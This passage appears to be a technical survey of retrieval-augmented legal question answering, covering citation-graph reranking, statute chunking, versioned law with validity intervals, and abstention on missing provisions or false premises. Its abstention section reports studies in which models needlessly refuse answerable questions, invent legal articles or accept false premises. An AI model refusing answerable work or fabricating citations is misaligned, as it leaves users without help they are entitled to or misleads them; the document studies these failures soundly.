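Chae and colleagues built SearchFireSafety, a benchmark with 4,467 provisions from 131 statutes and regulations. They split the texts at the boundaries of articles, paragraphs and items, and put the name of the law in front of each piece. About 2% of the provisions contained tables or formulas that the official website shows only as images. GPT-4o transcribed these, and the researchers corrected the transcriptions.

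They also recorded which provisions cite which. The website hyperlinks references to other statutes, but often not those within the same statute ("the preceding Article"), so a program searched the text for such phrases. The result is a *citation graph*, in which each provision is a node and each citation is a link from one node to another.

The benchmark has 876 real questions with the agency's official answers. The officers cited the law in plain text, so the researchers used BM25 to propose matching provisions and then checked the matches by hand. A question has 1.5 gold provisions on average. Nearly half of the questions concern installation methods and technical standards. (A second set of questions, written by GPT-4o, tests whether models decline to answer when a provision is missing.)

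### Ranking with citations

The proposed method, *structure-aware reranking*, starts with an ordinary dense search and takes the 15 best results as seeds. Each seed passes part of its score to the provisions it cites. A provision n receives the bonus

B(n) = (1 / L(n)) × Σ S(s) / L(s)

where the sum runs over the seeds s that cite n, and S(s) is a seed's similarity to the question. L is the logarithm of a number of links plus 1. For a seed, it counts the links going out, so a seed that cites many provisions gives less to each. For n, it counts the links coming in from the whole corpus, which holds back provisions that everything cites, such as the first article of an act. The final score is

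score(n) = S(n) + β × B(n) × (1 − S(n))

with β = 0.3. The last factor makes the bonus small for provisions that already score highly.

Suppose the fire-safety decree cites three provisions and has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, while Article 119 has a similarity of 0.50. An irrelevant article scores 0.53 and gets no bonus. In the table, the number of provisions citing Article 119 varies, and all logarithms are natural.

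| Provisions citing Article 119 | Bonus B | Final score | Ahead of the irrelevant article? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.80 / (ln 4 × ln 8) = 0.278 | 0.542 | yes |
| 100 | 0.80 / (ln 4 × ln 101) = 0.125 | 0.519 | no |

The formula's penalty for popular provisions therefore applies to general definitions, such as that of floor area, as well as to generic opening articles, even though the definitions are useful because many rules depend on them.

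### What the citations added

Chae and colleagues tested the method with two embedding models, then with a version of the stronger model that they trained on machine-written questions about the same corpus.

| Method | Recall at 10 | Recall at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 48.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3, fused with BM25 | 45.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3, with citations | 53.3% | 73.5% |
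| BGE-M3 | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| BGE-M3, fused with BM25 | 49.8% | 71.8% |
| BGE-M3, with citations | 54.7% | 74.6% |
| BGE-M3, fine-tuned | 57.3% | 75.2% |
| BGE-M3, fine-tuned, with citations | 58.4% | 76.3% |

Citations raised recall at 10 by 4.6 points with Qwen3 but by only 0.9 with BGE-M3, the stronger model. With 876 questions and one gold provision each, 0.9 points is about eight questions. The study reports no significance test for this gain, which also depends on β, and the researchers seem to have chosen β using the same questions. At β = 0.5, recall at 10 with BGE-M3 was 53.7%, slightly below the result without citations. Switching from Qwen3 to BGE-M3 helped more than adding citations to Qwen3 did. Rank fusion with BM25 hurt both models, as it did in the Greek benchmark. In both cases, BM25 was much weaker than the method it was combined with.

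The gain may be small partly because the method follows only one citation from each seed, while a chain from an act through a decree and a rule to a technical standard has three links. Many questions also have only one gold provision, which an ordinary search may find without help. Still, citations do reach provisions that similarity misses. They led to a gold provision at a rate of 0.156, nearly four times the rate for links between texts with similar embeddings (0.041).

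Better retrieval could still improve the answers substantially. A language model judged 24.5% of GPT-4o's answers correct when GPT-4o worked from memory, 44.0% when it received the top five provisions from BGE-M3, and 59.0% when it received the gold provisions. The judge agreed with human raters on 88% of answers and was usually too strict when it disagreed. Chae and colleagues did not generate answers from the reranked results, so it is unclear whether the extra provisions would have corrected any wrong answers.

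*KoBLEX* (2025), another Korean benchmark, focuses on questions that need several provisions. It has 226 scenarios, each with the provisions that support the answer. Its search method has a language model draft provisions that might apply, then uses the drafts to search for the real ones. For the windowless floor, a model might draft a definition of floor area, which would resemble Article 119 far more than the original question does. This works only if the model identifies the need for a second rule, whereas a citation graph already records the link between the two rules.

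### Where to cut the text

Citations can link only pieces of text that are in the index, so it matters where the system splits the text. In their German Civil Code study, Prior and colleagues compared 21 ways to split the text and found that whole sections and subsections worked best. Sentences and single legal statements did slightly worse, but the difference from whole sections was not statistically significant. Every other method did significantly worse than whole sections.

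One of those methods lets a language model decide where each chunk ends. In the study's example, it split section 112 in two. The first chunk ended with the rule that a minor can make the contracts a business involves if a legal representative has authorised the minor to run it. The second began with the exception for transactions that need a family court's approval. A system that retrieved only the first chunk would overstate what the minor can do.

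Other methods group provisions on similar subjects and index one vector, or one written summary, per group. Prior and colleagues suggest that averaging blurs the details that distinguish a rule from its neighbours. The scoring may also have contributed, because a chunk that covers five sections returns all five and fills half of the ten places. But repeating the test with 25 places gave the same overall result, so the scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

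The complicated methods were also slow to prepare. Indexing whole sections took 51 seconds. Having a language model write a short introduction for every piece took 38 to 52 minutes, building a tree of summaries took three to six hours, and letting the model choose the boundaries between pieces took nine to twelve hours. An operator has to repeat at least part of this work whenever the law changes.

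Fixed windows also did badly in *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026), which used 3,730 questions from NitiBench, a 2025 benchmark of Thai law. Each question had one gold section. With fixed windows, that section was among the first five results for 59.4% of the questions, compared with 86.1% with whole sections.

Much of this gap comes from the scoring. For 1,105 questions, the gold section was longer than a window, and the test counted fixed windows as failing on all of them, even if the search found the part with the answer. On the other 2,625 questions, fixed windows reached 84.5%. The German result is better evidence against fixed windows because a window there got credit for every section it came from.

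### Adding headings and referenced text

Even a chunk that holds a whole section lacks the headings above it and the text of the provisions it refers to. StrucChunk, a method by Singh and colleagues, adds this context before indexing. It keeps a section whole unless it is very long and puts its path in the statute at the front, such as "CrPC 1973 > Chapter XII > Section 167" for India's Code of Criminal Procedure. It then appends 200-character summaries of up to three provisions the section refers to.

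This could help with Article 12 of the invented Housing Code, which refers to Article 31 for the form of notice. Article 31 has only 149 characters, so its full text would fit within the limit. A search that found Article 12 would then also give the model the rule on email and the start of the notice period. The limit is a bigger problem for the Korean case. Article 119 covers several measurements, and floor area is third in its list, so a short summary could easily omit it.

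Headings help distinguish provisions that look alike. In India's Code of Civil Procedure, "Rule 1" appears under 51 different Orders. Sections 27 and 89/1 of the Thai Revenue Code both deal with charges for late payment but are in different chapters and cover different obligations.

The Thai test separates the effect of whole sections from that of the additions.

| Indexed text | All questions | Gold section refers to another (1,211) | Other questions (2,519) |
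|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows | 59.4% | 49.1% | 64.4% |
| Whole sections | 86.1% | 81.3% | 88.4% |
| Whole sections with path and referenced text | 85.6% | 83.2% | 86.8% |

The additions gained about 23 questions in the first group and lost about 40 in the second. The extra text probably makes a section's embedding less specific, which hurts when the section is already self-contained.

This was only a partial test of either addition. The path in the Thai data contained only the name of the law and the section number, without the chapter that would distinguish sections 27 and 89/1. Because each question has a single gold section, the score measures only whether the search found the section that makes the reference, not whether the model received enough of the other section to answer correctly.

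StrucChunk looks much better on Indian criminal procedure, where the expected section was among the first five results for 80.4% of 501 questions, compared with 55.7% for the best system using ordinary chunks. But many of these questions include the number of the section they are about, and the path adds the same number to the chunk. Keyword search over StrucChunk's chunks found the expected section for every question about cross-references, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the numbers in the questions. Laypeople rarely know these numbers. The annotations are also uncertain, because AI partly wrote the questions and the paper gives the agreement with an independent law graduate only as "X/100".

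A system can also follow references after the search by adding the cited sections to the results. According to Singh and colleagues, the original NitiBench study found that this did not consistently improve the answers. Performance stopped improving after two steps on questions with one gold section, but kept improving for up to six steps on tax questions with several. This fits the Korean results, since following references can help only when the answer depends on more than one provision.

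A search of a large collection may also return a passage that fits the question but comes from the wrong document. For example, a paragraph on notice periods in a law on commercial leases may look much like the one in the Housing Code. Reuter and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*. They put a short summary of the whole document in front of each of its chunks, and report that this reduced such errors. Singh and colleagues regard the summary and the path as complementary additions, because the summary helps to find the right document and the path helps to find the right place in it.

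### Keeping every version

The name of the law does not help a system choose between versions of the same article. In 2022, Korea split its National Fire Safety Code into a performance code and a technical code. Chae and colleagues report that search engines often still rank pages with the old code first, because those pages have accumulated more clicks over the years. Models trained on older text, such as GPT-4o, often repeat the obsolete standards.

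Chae and colleagues avoided this by including only law in force on 30 April 2025. Their corpus therefore suits questions about current duties but not, for example, a dispute about a building that was inspected in 2020. For that, a system needs every version of a provision along with its *validity interval*, the period during which the version was in force. A version is valid on date T if

start date ≤ T < end date

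The old version of Article 31 of the Housing Code, which requires a registered letter, has an end date of 1 January 2025. The new version starts on that day and has no end date yet.

Old versions of statutes can be hard to get. France publishes the full history of each article through an official service. Germany has no official, machine-readable archive of past versions, so Prior and colleagues used a private website, buzer.de, to write their 312 questions about changes in six German statutes. For Chinese law, *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) had law students identify the provisions that changed significantly in three statutes. Its corpus covers 13 amendment versions from 2000 to 2025 and gives each provision a start and end date.

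Adding old versions to an index creates a new problem, because they can outrank the current ones. Suppose someone asks today how a student gives notice, and the prompt has room for two provisions. If the retriever ranks Article 12 first, the old Article 31 second and the new Article 31 third, the prompt will include the old Article 31 and leave out the new one.

| Order of steps | Provisions in the prompt |
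|---|---|
| Rank, keep two, then remove outdated versions | Article 12 |
| Remove outdated versions, rank, then keep two | Article 12 and the new Article 31 |

Removing outdated versions first keeps them from taking up places in the prompt. One article of the French tax code has had 94 versions, enough to fill every place in an ordinary prompt.

### Dated questions on French tax

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, solve the problem differently, by ranking articles first and then looking up the right version of each. Their corpus contains 32,436 versions of French tax provisions, from 1938 to changes that will take effect in 2031. The date matters because provisions change. For example, the standard rate of corporate tax in Article 219 fell in four steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022.

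The search index contains three versions of each article (the first, the middle one and the last). The system takes the top five articles from a combined keyword and embedding search, then gives the model the version of each that was valid on the date in the question. Indexing only three versions keeps the index small, but a rule that appeared only in the versions left out could be hard to find.

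The test has 209 questions about less familiar figures, such as allowances and thresholds. An answer counts as correct only if it names the right article and gives the figure for the right date. A program checks both, because a language model used as a judge might accept a wrong figure that it has memorized from current law.

| What the model received | Correct answers, average of 11 models |
|---|---|
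| No legal text | 3.0% |
| The current version of the right article | 2.7% |
| Five articles found by the search, in the right version | 98.3% |
| The right article in the right version | 99.1% |

Cymbler and colleagues point out that the low scores are partly a result of how they designed the test. They kept only questions that no model had answered correctly from memory in four attempts. They also removed questions whose answer still appeared in the current text, so the current text contains the answer to only one of the final questions. A search limited to current versions can never return an old one, so it was bound to score 0% at finding the right version. These results don't show how often outdated text causes errors in practice.

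The high scores are more informative, because they show that models can almost always read the right figure from the right version. But finding that version was unusually easy, because the question stated the relevant date and, in 84% of cases, the article number. The answer was also a single number.

### Dated law in Thai court cases

NitiBench+ gives a better idea of how much outdated law affects ordinary legal questions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite at least one provision that has since changed or disappeared. The share was 67% for the Supreme Court and 23% for a more recent appeal court. A decision counts even if only one cited provision has changed, and even if the new wording leaves the rule intact. In the benchmark, 65% of citations are still current.

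In their test of 13 open models, reading the version of a provision in force at the time instead of the current one raised scores by an average of 0.25 out of 10 across all questions with amended provisions, including those where only the wording had changed. The gain was 0.79 where a provision had been repealed, since the current law had no replacement for it, and almost zero (0.01) where the law was unchanged. Most of the benefit was in the legal reasoning. Agreement with the court's outcome rose by only 1.6 percentage points on amended law and 4.5 on repealed law.

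When the models had to search for the provisions themselves, the gains from a dated index were smaller, at 0.11 and 0.47. The search found 40% of the gold sections among current texts and 48% among texts filtered by the date of the decision. Since even the filtered search missed more than half, finding the provision is a bigger problem than choosing its version for questions based on the facts of real cases.

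A Thai amendment shows how a cross-reference can change over time. Section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act used to protect certain buyers who had acted in good faith from the effects of "the two preceding sections". In 1999 the legislature replaced these words with "Section 115". The protection no longer covered section 114, under which a court had cancelled a sale in a 1996 case. The two versions are nearly identical, but they lead to opposite outcomes for that buyer. A citation graph for past law therefore needs dates on its links as well as on its provisions.

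Benchmarks rarely test any of this. Of the 53 legal benchmarks Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined, nine record which version of a statute an answer uses, and none grades a model on it. The French test arguably comes close, since only the figure valid on the stated date counts as correct. Benchmarks with a fixed corpus also go out of date. Two years after the researchers collected the law for the original NitiBench, 2.3% of the citations in its main set no longer matched the current text.

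### Which date counts

A validity interval shows when a text was in force, but not always which cases it governs. Legislatures often add *transitional rules*, which determine how a change affects existing contracts, pending cases or past events. For example, the act that amended Article 31 might keep leases signed before 2025 subject to the old text until the end of 2025.

| Lease signed | Notice given | Version in force on that day | Version that governs |
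|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | November 2024 | old | old (registered letter) |
| March 2023 | June 2025 | new | old (registered letter) |
| February 2025 | June 2025 | new | new (letter or email) |
| March 2023 | February 2026 | new | new (letter or email) |

Filtering by the date of the notice fails in the second case because the system also needs the date of the lease, which the student may not have mentioned, and the transitional rule. That rule may appear only in the amending act, in which case a corpus limited to the code would not contain it.

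De Martim separates three questions that a single date isn't enough to answer: what the text was on a given day, whether it was in force, and whether it applied to the events in question. He also distinguishes the time when a rule has legal effect from the time when the official database recorded it. The recording time matters if, for example, a correction appears in March and a client asks whether the advice they received in February was careless.

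The Thai benchmark uses the date of the court's decision, which is not always the right one. Some of its questions involve statutes that the legislature had repealed before the court ruled, presumably because the events happened before the repeal. For these questions, a strict filter by decision date would remove the law that the court applied. The French questions name the tax year, which avoids this problem.

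*LexKairos* (2026) tests the necessary abilities separately. Some tasks cover when a version took effect or which version was in force at a given time, others cover the timeline of a case, and a third group combines the two. The closest evidence on transitional problems is the Chinese study by Huang and colleagues, in which models regularly chose the new Civil Code for events that older statutes governed. Those models worked without retrieved text, so it is still unclear how well a system would do with the old statutes and the transitional rules in its index.

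### Storing the history as a graph

Several designs store the history of the law explicitly. De Martim compares four, which a system can combine. The examples apply them to Article 31.

| Design | What it stores | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | a full copy of the code after each change | What did Article 31 say in November 2024? | unchanged articles appear many times in the search results |
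| Dated links | a start and end date for each relation | Which version of Article 31 was in force in November 2024? | no record of which act made the change |
| Events | each amending act, linked to the versions before and after it | What did Article 31 say before the latest amending act? | rarely used in existing legal search systems |
| Two timelines | dates of legal effect and dates of recording | What did the official database contain when the lawyer gave advice? | rarely available in legal search systems |

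He recommends combining the last two. In such a graph, the amending act is a separate node. It links to the registered-letter version of Article 31, which it ended, and to the email version, which it created. Other links connect each provision to the article, chapter and statute that contain it.

The links come from the official structure of the law. In Graph RAG, a more general method, a language model extracts names and relations from the documents and groups whatever seems related. Applied to the Housing Code, Graph RAG might group Articles 9 and 14 because both concern the start or end of a lease, but miss that Article 12 depends on Article 31. The 2023 graph retriever for Belgian law used the official headings, but only to improve a similarity score.

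### Can similarity search be good enough?

De Martim argues in a June 2026 paper that similarity search cannot guarantee legally adequate results, however good the embeddings become, because the conditions that make a provision the right one do not depend on similarity. The provision must have been in force on the relevant date, an official act must have given it force, and the system must be able to supply the context that gives it meaning.

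For example, Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution lists social rights, and an amendment added housing in 2000. If someone asks whether the right to housing existed in 1999, the current text is the closest match because it contains the word "housing", but the correct answer comes from an older version that does not mention it.

Unlike similarity, legal dependence also has a direction. A reader needs Article 31 to know how to give notice under Article 12, but can understand Article 31 without Article 12. A list of the ten most similar provisions may also omit an eleventh that is just as necessary.

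De Martim therefore sets three conditions for an adequate result. The system must be able to supply the context of every provision it returns. It must return only versions valid on the relevant date and, if none exists, report that instead of substituting the nearest one. It must also be able to trace each version back to the acts that produced it. Language models may interpret the question and write the answer, but fixed, repeatable procedures must select the versions and follow the links.

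The argument shows convincingly that similarity search can't guarantee the right version of a law. A similarity score contains no information about dates unless someone adds it, and two nearly identical versions will have nearly identical scores. But the argument doesn't show how often similarity search fails, or that a system needs a full graph to avoid the failures. Cymbler and colleagues note that SAT-Graph RAG, de Martim's earlier design for such a graph, has been tested only in a qualitative case study on the Brazilian constitution.

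Their own results support part of his argument and weaken another part. The French system chose versions by a fixed rule, as he recommends, and that rule accounts for nearly all of its success. But it needed only a table of dates to apply the rule, and it found the articles with ordinary similarity search. For questions that state a date and depend on one provision, a graph could have added at most 1.7 percentage points. A graph may be more useful for questions about what a particular act changed, or about chains of provisions with separate histories, but no published comparison of the two designs covers such questions.

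A fixed procedure also depends on its data. If the graph lacks the transitional rule for older leases, the procedure will return the wrong version of Article 31 every time, even though the amendment history it attaches is complete and correct. Some changes are hard to record. For example, a new statute can repeal an old rule without naming it, and lawyers may disagree about whether it did. De Martim proposes that the system flag such cases for a person to decide.

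Courts can also change what a provision means without changing its text, and a table of statutory versions would not show the change. The Brazilian constitution's presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that it did not prevent imprisonment after a failed first appeal, reversed that position in 2009, restored it in 2016 and reversed it again in 2019.

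## Missing provisions, false premises and refusal, from 2025

A legal question answering system should not simply answer when the provisions in its prompt do not settle the question, or when the question assumes a rule that does not exist. In the first case, a student might ask what day the lease will end, and the search might find Article 12 of the invented Housing Code but miss Article 31, which fixes the start of the notice period. In the second, a student might ask which article allows the landlord to keep the deposit when a tenant leaves early. The Code has no such article, but a search will still return Article 9 because it is about deposits.

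In both cases the prompt lacks the rule the user asks about, and the reader can't tell from the prompt alone whether the search missed the rule or the legislature never made it. If the search missed it, the system should search again or say what it could not find. If the rule does not exist, the system should correct the user, but this is safe only after a thorough search. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the provisions in the prompt do not settle the question.

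### Questions that need two provisions

Chae and colleagues tested abstention in the second part of SearchFireSafety, their benchmark of Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions about pairs of provisions in which the first refers to the second for a detail. One question, based on the rules for windowless floors, asks for the definition of floor area, which only the second provision contains. The researchers removed 1,076 questions that could be answered from the first provision alone and 58 that could not be answered even with both. After format checks, 3,395 remained.

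Five models answered the questions with neither provision, with only the first, and with both. Each question had five options, one of which was that the given information is not enough. With only the first provision, this option was correct, and the prompt told the models to choose it if the text did not contain the answer.

| Model | Neither: correct | One: abstained (correct) | Both: correct | Both: wrong | Both: abstained |
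|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 72.1% | 85.2% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 54.4% | 86.1% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 58.4% | 52.3% | 81.7% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 51.3% | 79.5% | 14.9% | 5.7% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 43.0% | 84.5% | 10.2% | 5.3% |

GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than Qwen3-32B but needlessly refused three times as often. A test with complete evidence would rank Qwen3-32B slightly higher. If a search found both provisions for 80% of questions and only the first for the rest, GPT-4o would give a wrong or unsupported answer to 0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 27.9 = 6.6% of all questions and needlessly refuse 10.7%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures would be 16.7% and 3.6%.

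An unsupported answer in this test can still be correct. Without any provisions, the models answered 56% to 67% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. They must often have known the rule or inferred it from the options. Some of the answers they gave with only one provision were therefore probably correct in law, but the test counts them all as failures. This standard is sensible for a system whose answers must rest on the text it cites, but it doesn't measure how often users would receive false information.

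The format also rules out a partial answer. A good reply to the student would give the two-month period in Article 12 and say that the search had not found when it begins.

### Why legal training reduced abstention

Chae and colleagues then trained the two Qwen3 models further on legal text. In this *continued pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token of legal documents, without questions or answers. Accuracy rose when the models had both provisions or neither, but fell when they had only one, because they answered more questions that they should have declined.

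Chae and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They think the training made the models more fluent in the subject and more likely to commit to an answer, but worse at judging what they did not know. This could be because statutes state rules and contain no examples of declining to answer, so training on them may weaken what the models had learned about following an instruction to abstain.

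The models may also have learned the missing rules. A model that remembers the definition of floor area can answer correctly without the second provision, and the improvement with neither provision suggests that the models had learned something like this. The reported accuracy does not show whether they remembered or guessed. Checking which options they chose could help, because mostly correct choices would point to memory and scattered ones to guessing.

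Both are a problem for an operator. A model that supplies the missing rule from memory has no retrieved text to cite for it, and may keep giving the old version after an amendment.

### The same problem in newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and no one appears to have repeated this test on current models. The closest test on statutes is *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), which gave models real legal-aid questions with all, some or none of the Korean provisions needed. The model had to pick the missing statute from three candidates, or answer that it needed nothing more. The wrong candidates were statutes that courts cite alongside the right one but that lead to the opposite conclusion.

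| Model | All provisions | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 88.5% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97.3% | 65.1% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 100.0% | 63.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 99.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 32.7% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 87.8% | 65.4% | 71.5% |

GPT-5 and Gemini almost always recognised complete evidence but did much worse when part of it was missing. Qwen3 without reasoning scored best on partial evidence, probably because it requested another statute so readily. It requested one about two thirds of the time even when the evidence was complete.

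Jung and colleagues conclude that more reasoning lowers accuracy when the evidence is partial, perhaps because the model fills in what is missing from memory. Accuracy fell for GPT-5 and Qwen3 but rose by about a point for Gemini. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 study of general questions, found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. The Korean evidence is limited because all 279 questions come from 22 consultations. The scores also combine two errors, choosing the wrong statute and wrongly deciding that nothing is missing.

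Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested models available in October 2026, but on American case law. In each item, a court opinion cites an earlier case, and the model picks the statement of what that case decided. Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of 5,314 items and added the option "none of these".

| Model | Picked a statement when none was correct | Chose "none" when one was correct |
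|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev is a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It made the fewest wrong picks but rejected a correct statement about one time in four. The others in the table are small, cheap models that Demir ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Still, being newer does not by itself make a model abstain reliably.

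### Questions about rules that do not exist

A model needs to know the law well to notice a false premise. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested three freely available models on the GDPR and the Saudi data protection law, without retrieval. Some trap questions asked for an article that does not exist, and the models could answer that there is none. They did so for 89% of the GDPR traps but only 50% of the Saudi ones.

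The most effective traps exploited the different levels of Saudi law. One question asked which article of the law contains the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, but that deadline is in the implementing regulations. The models invented an article in six of nine answers to traps of this type. They also described the content of Article 32, which the legislature had repealed, in two of four answers. These samples are tiny, but the errors matter for retrieval too, because a system will have trouble correcting a false premise if its index doesn't record whether each text is a law or a regulation and whether it is still in force.

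A second type of question paired a real article with the subject of a different one. The models accepted the false pairing in 19.2% of 52 answers. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted false premises about Islamic law at similar rates, 18% to 25%.

Das and colleagues provide the main evidence on systems with retrieval. Their benchmark has only 13 questions with false premises, including one about how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. GPT-5 with BM25 made no unsupported claims on these questions, but a system with a true error rate of 20% would get the same result about one time in 18.

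The 142 questions written by a legal expert include many more false premises, 26 on the GDPR and 31 on Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows what share of the answers to these questions contain at least one unsupported claim.

| System | GDPR | Civil code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 + GPT-4 | 11.5% | 6.5% | 5 of 57 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 23.1% | 9.7% | 9 of 57 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 23.1% | 38.7% | 18 of 57 |
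| BM25 + GPT-5 | 30.8% | 32.3% | 18 of 57 |
| E5 + Llama | 30.8% | 54.8% | 25 of 57 |
| BM25 + Llama | 53.9% | 41.9% | 27 of 57 |

The two GPT-5 systems made errors in 23% to 39% of their answers. A count of 18 errors in 57 answers means the true rate could plausibly be about 20% to 45%. Questions with false premises were not always harder than others. For GPT-5 with BM25, the error rate on general research questions was half the false-premise rate for the GDPR (15.6%) but almost the same as it for the civil code (30.8%).

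These rates also do not measure how often a system accepted the premise. An answer that correctly rejects the registry requirement still counts as faulty if it adds one unsupported sentence. GPT-5 made more claims per answer than GPT-4, so it had more chances to include an unsupported one. An answer that accepts the premise could pass if the automatic checker finds support for each of its claims. A plain refusal contains no legal claims to fault, so a cautious system would score well even if it never corrected the user.

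Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, found that the commercial tools were most accurate on questions with false premises. In one exception, a tool accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had opposed the Supreme Court decision legalising same-sex marriage.

The two results conflict less than they appear to because the studies differed in method. Magesh and colleagues used only 22 false-premise questions and had people grade the answers. These graders accepted true additional statements, whereas the Luxembourg checker could mark such a statement as unsupported if the retrieved text did not contain it. The commercial tools also searched large collections of cases and commentary, which may have made common misunderstandings easier to find and correct. Neither study shows that false premises are a solved problem or the main cause of errors.

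### Testing whether the provisions suffice

The simplest way to test whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question is to use the retriever's scores. The system in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026), which answers questions about tax documents, abstains if the best result's similarity to the question is below a fixed threshold. This takes almost no extra computation and catches questions on subjects the collection does not cover.

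The similarity test does not work for questions that need two provisions. Article 12 closely matches a question about when a student lease ends, so the test passes even if Article 31 is missing. The test also passes when a student asks about keeping the deposit, because Article 9 is on the right subject. A high similarity shows only that the search found the right topic.

A program can also check whether each retrieved provision refers to another that is not in the prompt. If Article 12 refers to Article 31, for example, the program could fetch Article 31 before the reader answers. This check would catch the explicit references in SearchFireSafety, but it would miss definitions that apply without being cited. Many references have no bearing on the question, so a system that declined whenever a referenced provision was missing would refuse questions it could have answered.

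Developers can instead train a model to judge answers by the text in the prompt. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, did this with 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each prompt contained ten passages, which either included the one that supports the answer or left out its whole topic. Four models wrote answers. When the supporting passage was missing, the preferred answer was always a refusal. When it was present, attempts to answer ranked above refusals, and better-supported attempts ranked higher.

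A *reward model* learns from such pairs to score the preferred answer higher, and developers can use its scores to train a reader. An answer's length can distort these scores. One common score is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each token.

| Response | Tokens | Probability of each | Sum of logarithms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | 0.5 | −6.9 | −0.69 |
| Full answer | 200 | 0.9 | −21.1 | −0.11 |

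The sum favours the refusal only because it is short, while the average favours the full answer. Franzone and colleagues used the average on their legal benchmark and added training pairs with balanced lengths. Their best model chose the preferred answer up to 25.6 percentage points more often than before training. On Housing Statute QA, an American benchmark, the gain was 16.2 points, so the skill seems to transfer between fields of law. These figures measure how well a model scores other models' answers, not whether a reader model trained on those scores would refuse at the right times.

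### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A system that gives its answers confidence scores can refuse when a score is too low, but this works only if wrong answers tend to score lower than correct ones. When Alrajeh asked the models how confident they were, the average was 0.91 for invented citations and 0.95 for correct answers, so no threshold would separate the two well. The decision models in Demir's study did better. With its default settings, Perplexity's pplx-decider picked a statement in 56.5% of the items where none was correct, and chose "none" in 1.8% of the items that did have a correct statement. A stricter threshold lowered the first figure to 42.3% and raised the second to 4.2%.

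*Conformal* methods choose the threshold from labelled examples so that the error rate stays below a target. Faria and colleagues use one in LabourCrew, their system for Bangladeshi labour law. Each claim gets a trust score based on whether its cited provisions are among those retrieved, whether its quotations are exact, how the search found the provisions, and how confident the model is. A legal reviewer labels a sample of claims as faithful to the law or not. The system then uses the lowest threshold τ for which

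n / (n + 1) × R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labelled claims, R(τ) is the false-accept rate among them at threshold τ, and α is the target of 10%. The method requires an error rate that never increases as the threshold rises, such as the share of all claims that are unfaithful and accepted. With 99 labelled claims, the sample may contain at most nine false accepts, because 0.99 × 9/99 + 0.01 = 0.10. With fewer than nine labelled claims, no threshold meets the condition, and the system rejects everything.

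The guarantee is that the expected false-accept rate on future claims is at most α if those claims are *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, which roughly means that both behave like random draws from the same pool. The expectation is an average over possible samples of labelled and future claims. The guarantee does not imply that a particular accepted claim has a 90% chance of being right, or that the rate is below 10% for every kind of question. Errors could be rare on simple lookups and common on questions that combine provisions. Exchangeability also fails after an amendment, because the labels then describe the old law.

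In the LabourCrew test, the false-accept rate was 8.1%, compared with 14.7% when a language model decided directly which claims to accept. The system accepted 87.6% of claims. If the 8.1% is a share of all claims, about 9% of the accepted ones were unfaithful.

No component of the trust score tests whether the quoted text entails the claim, so a threshold can only bring the rate low enough by rejecting more claims. The test also provides little evidence about missing rules, because the team wrote all 500 questions from the text of the statute, so the statute answers each one.

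### Checking the premise first

A system can also examine the question before answering it. If the user names an article, a program can look up whether it exists and is in force. If the user only describes a rule, the system has to search for it, and an empty result may mean only that the search failed.

Asking a model whether a question's premise is true works poorly, at least with small models. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which contained a false premise. The models' confidence in their answers barely distinguished the two halves, ranking a sound question above a faulty one 49% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. Asking directly about the premise reached 64% to 67% on four models, but the fifth did worse than chance.

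When Wagner instructed a model to challenge false premises, the model also challenged sound ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Signals from the model's internal activations worked better, at 69% to 78%, and using them to decide when to issue the instruction tripled the share of challenges that were justified. This approach requires access to the model's internals, which operators do not have for most commercial models.

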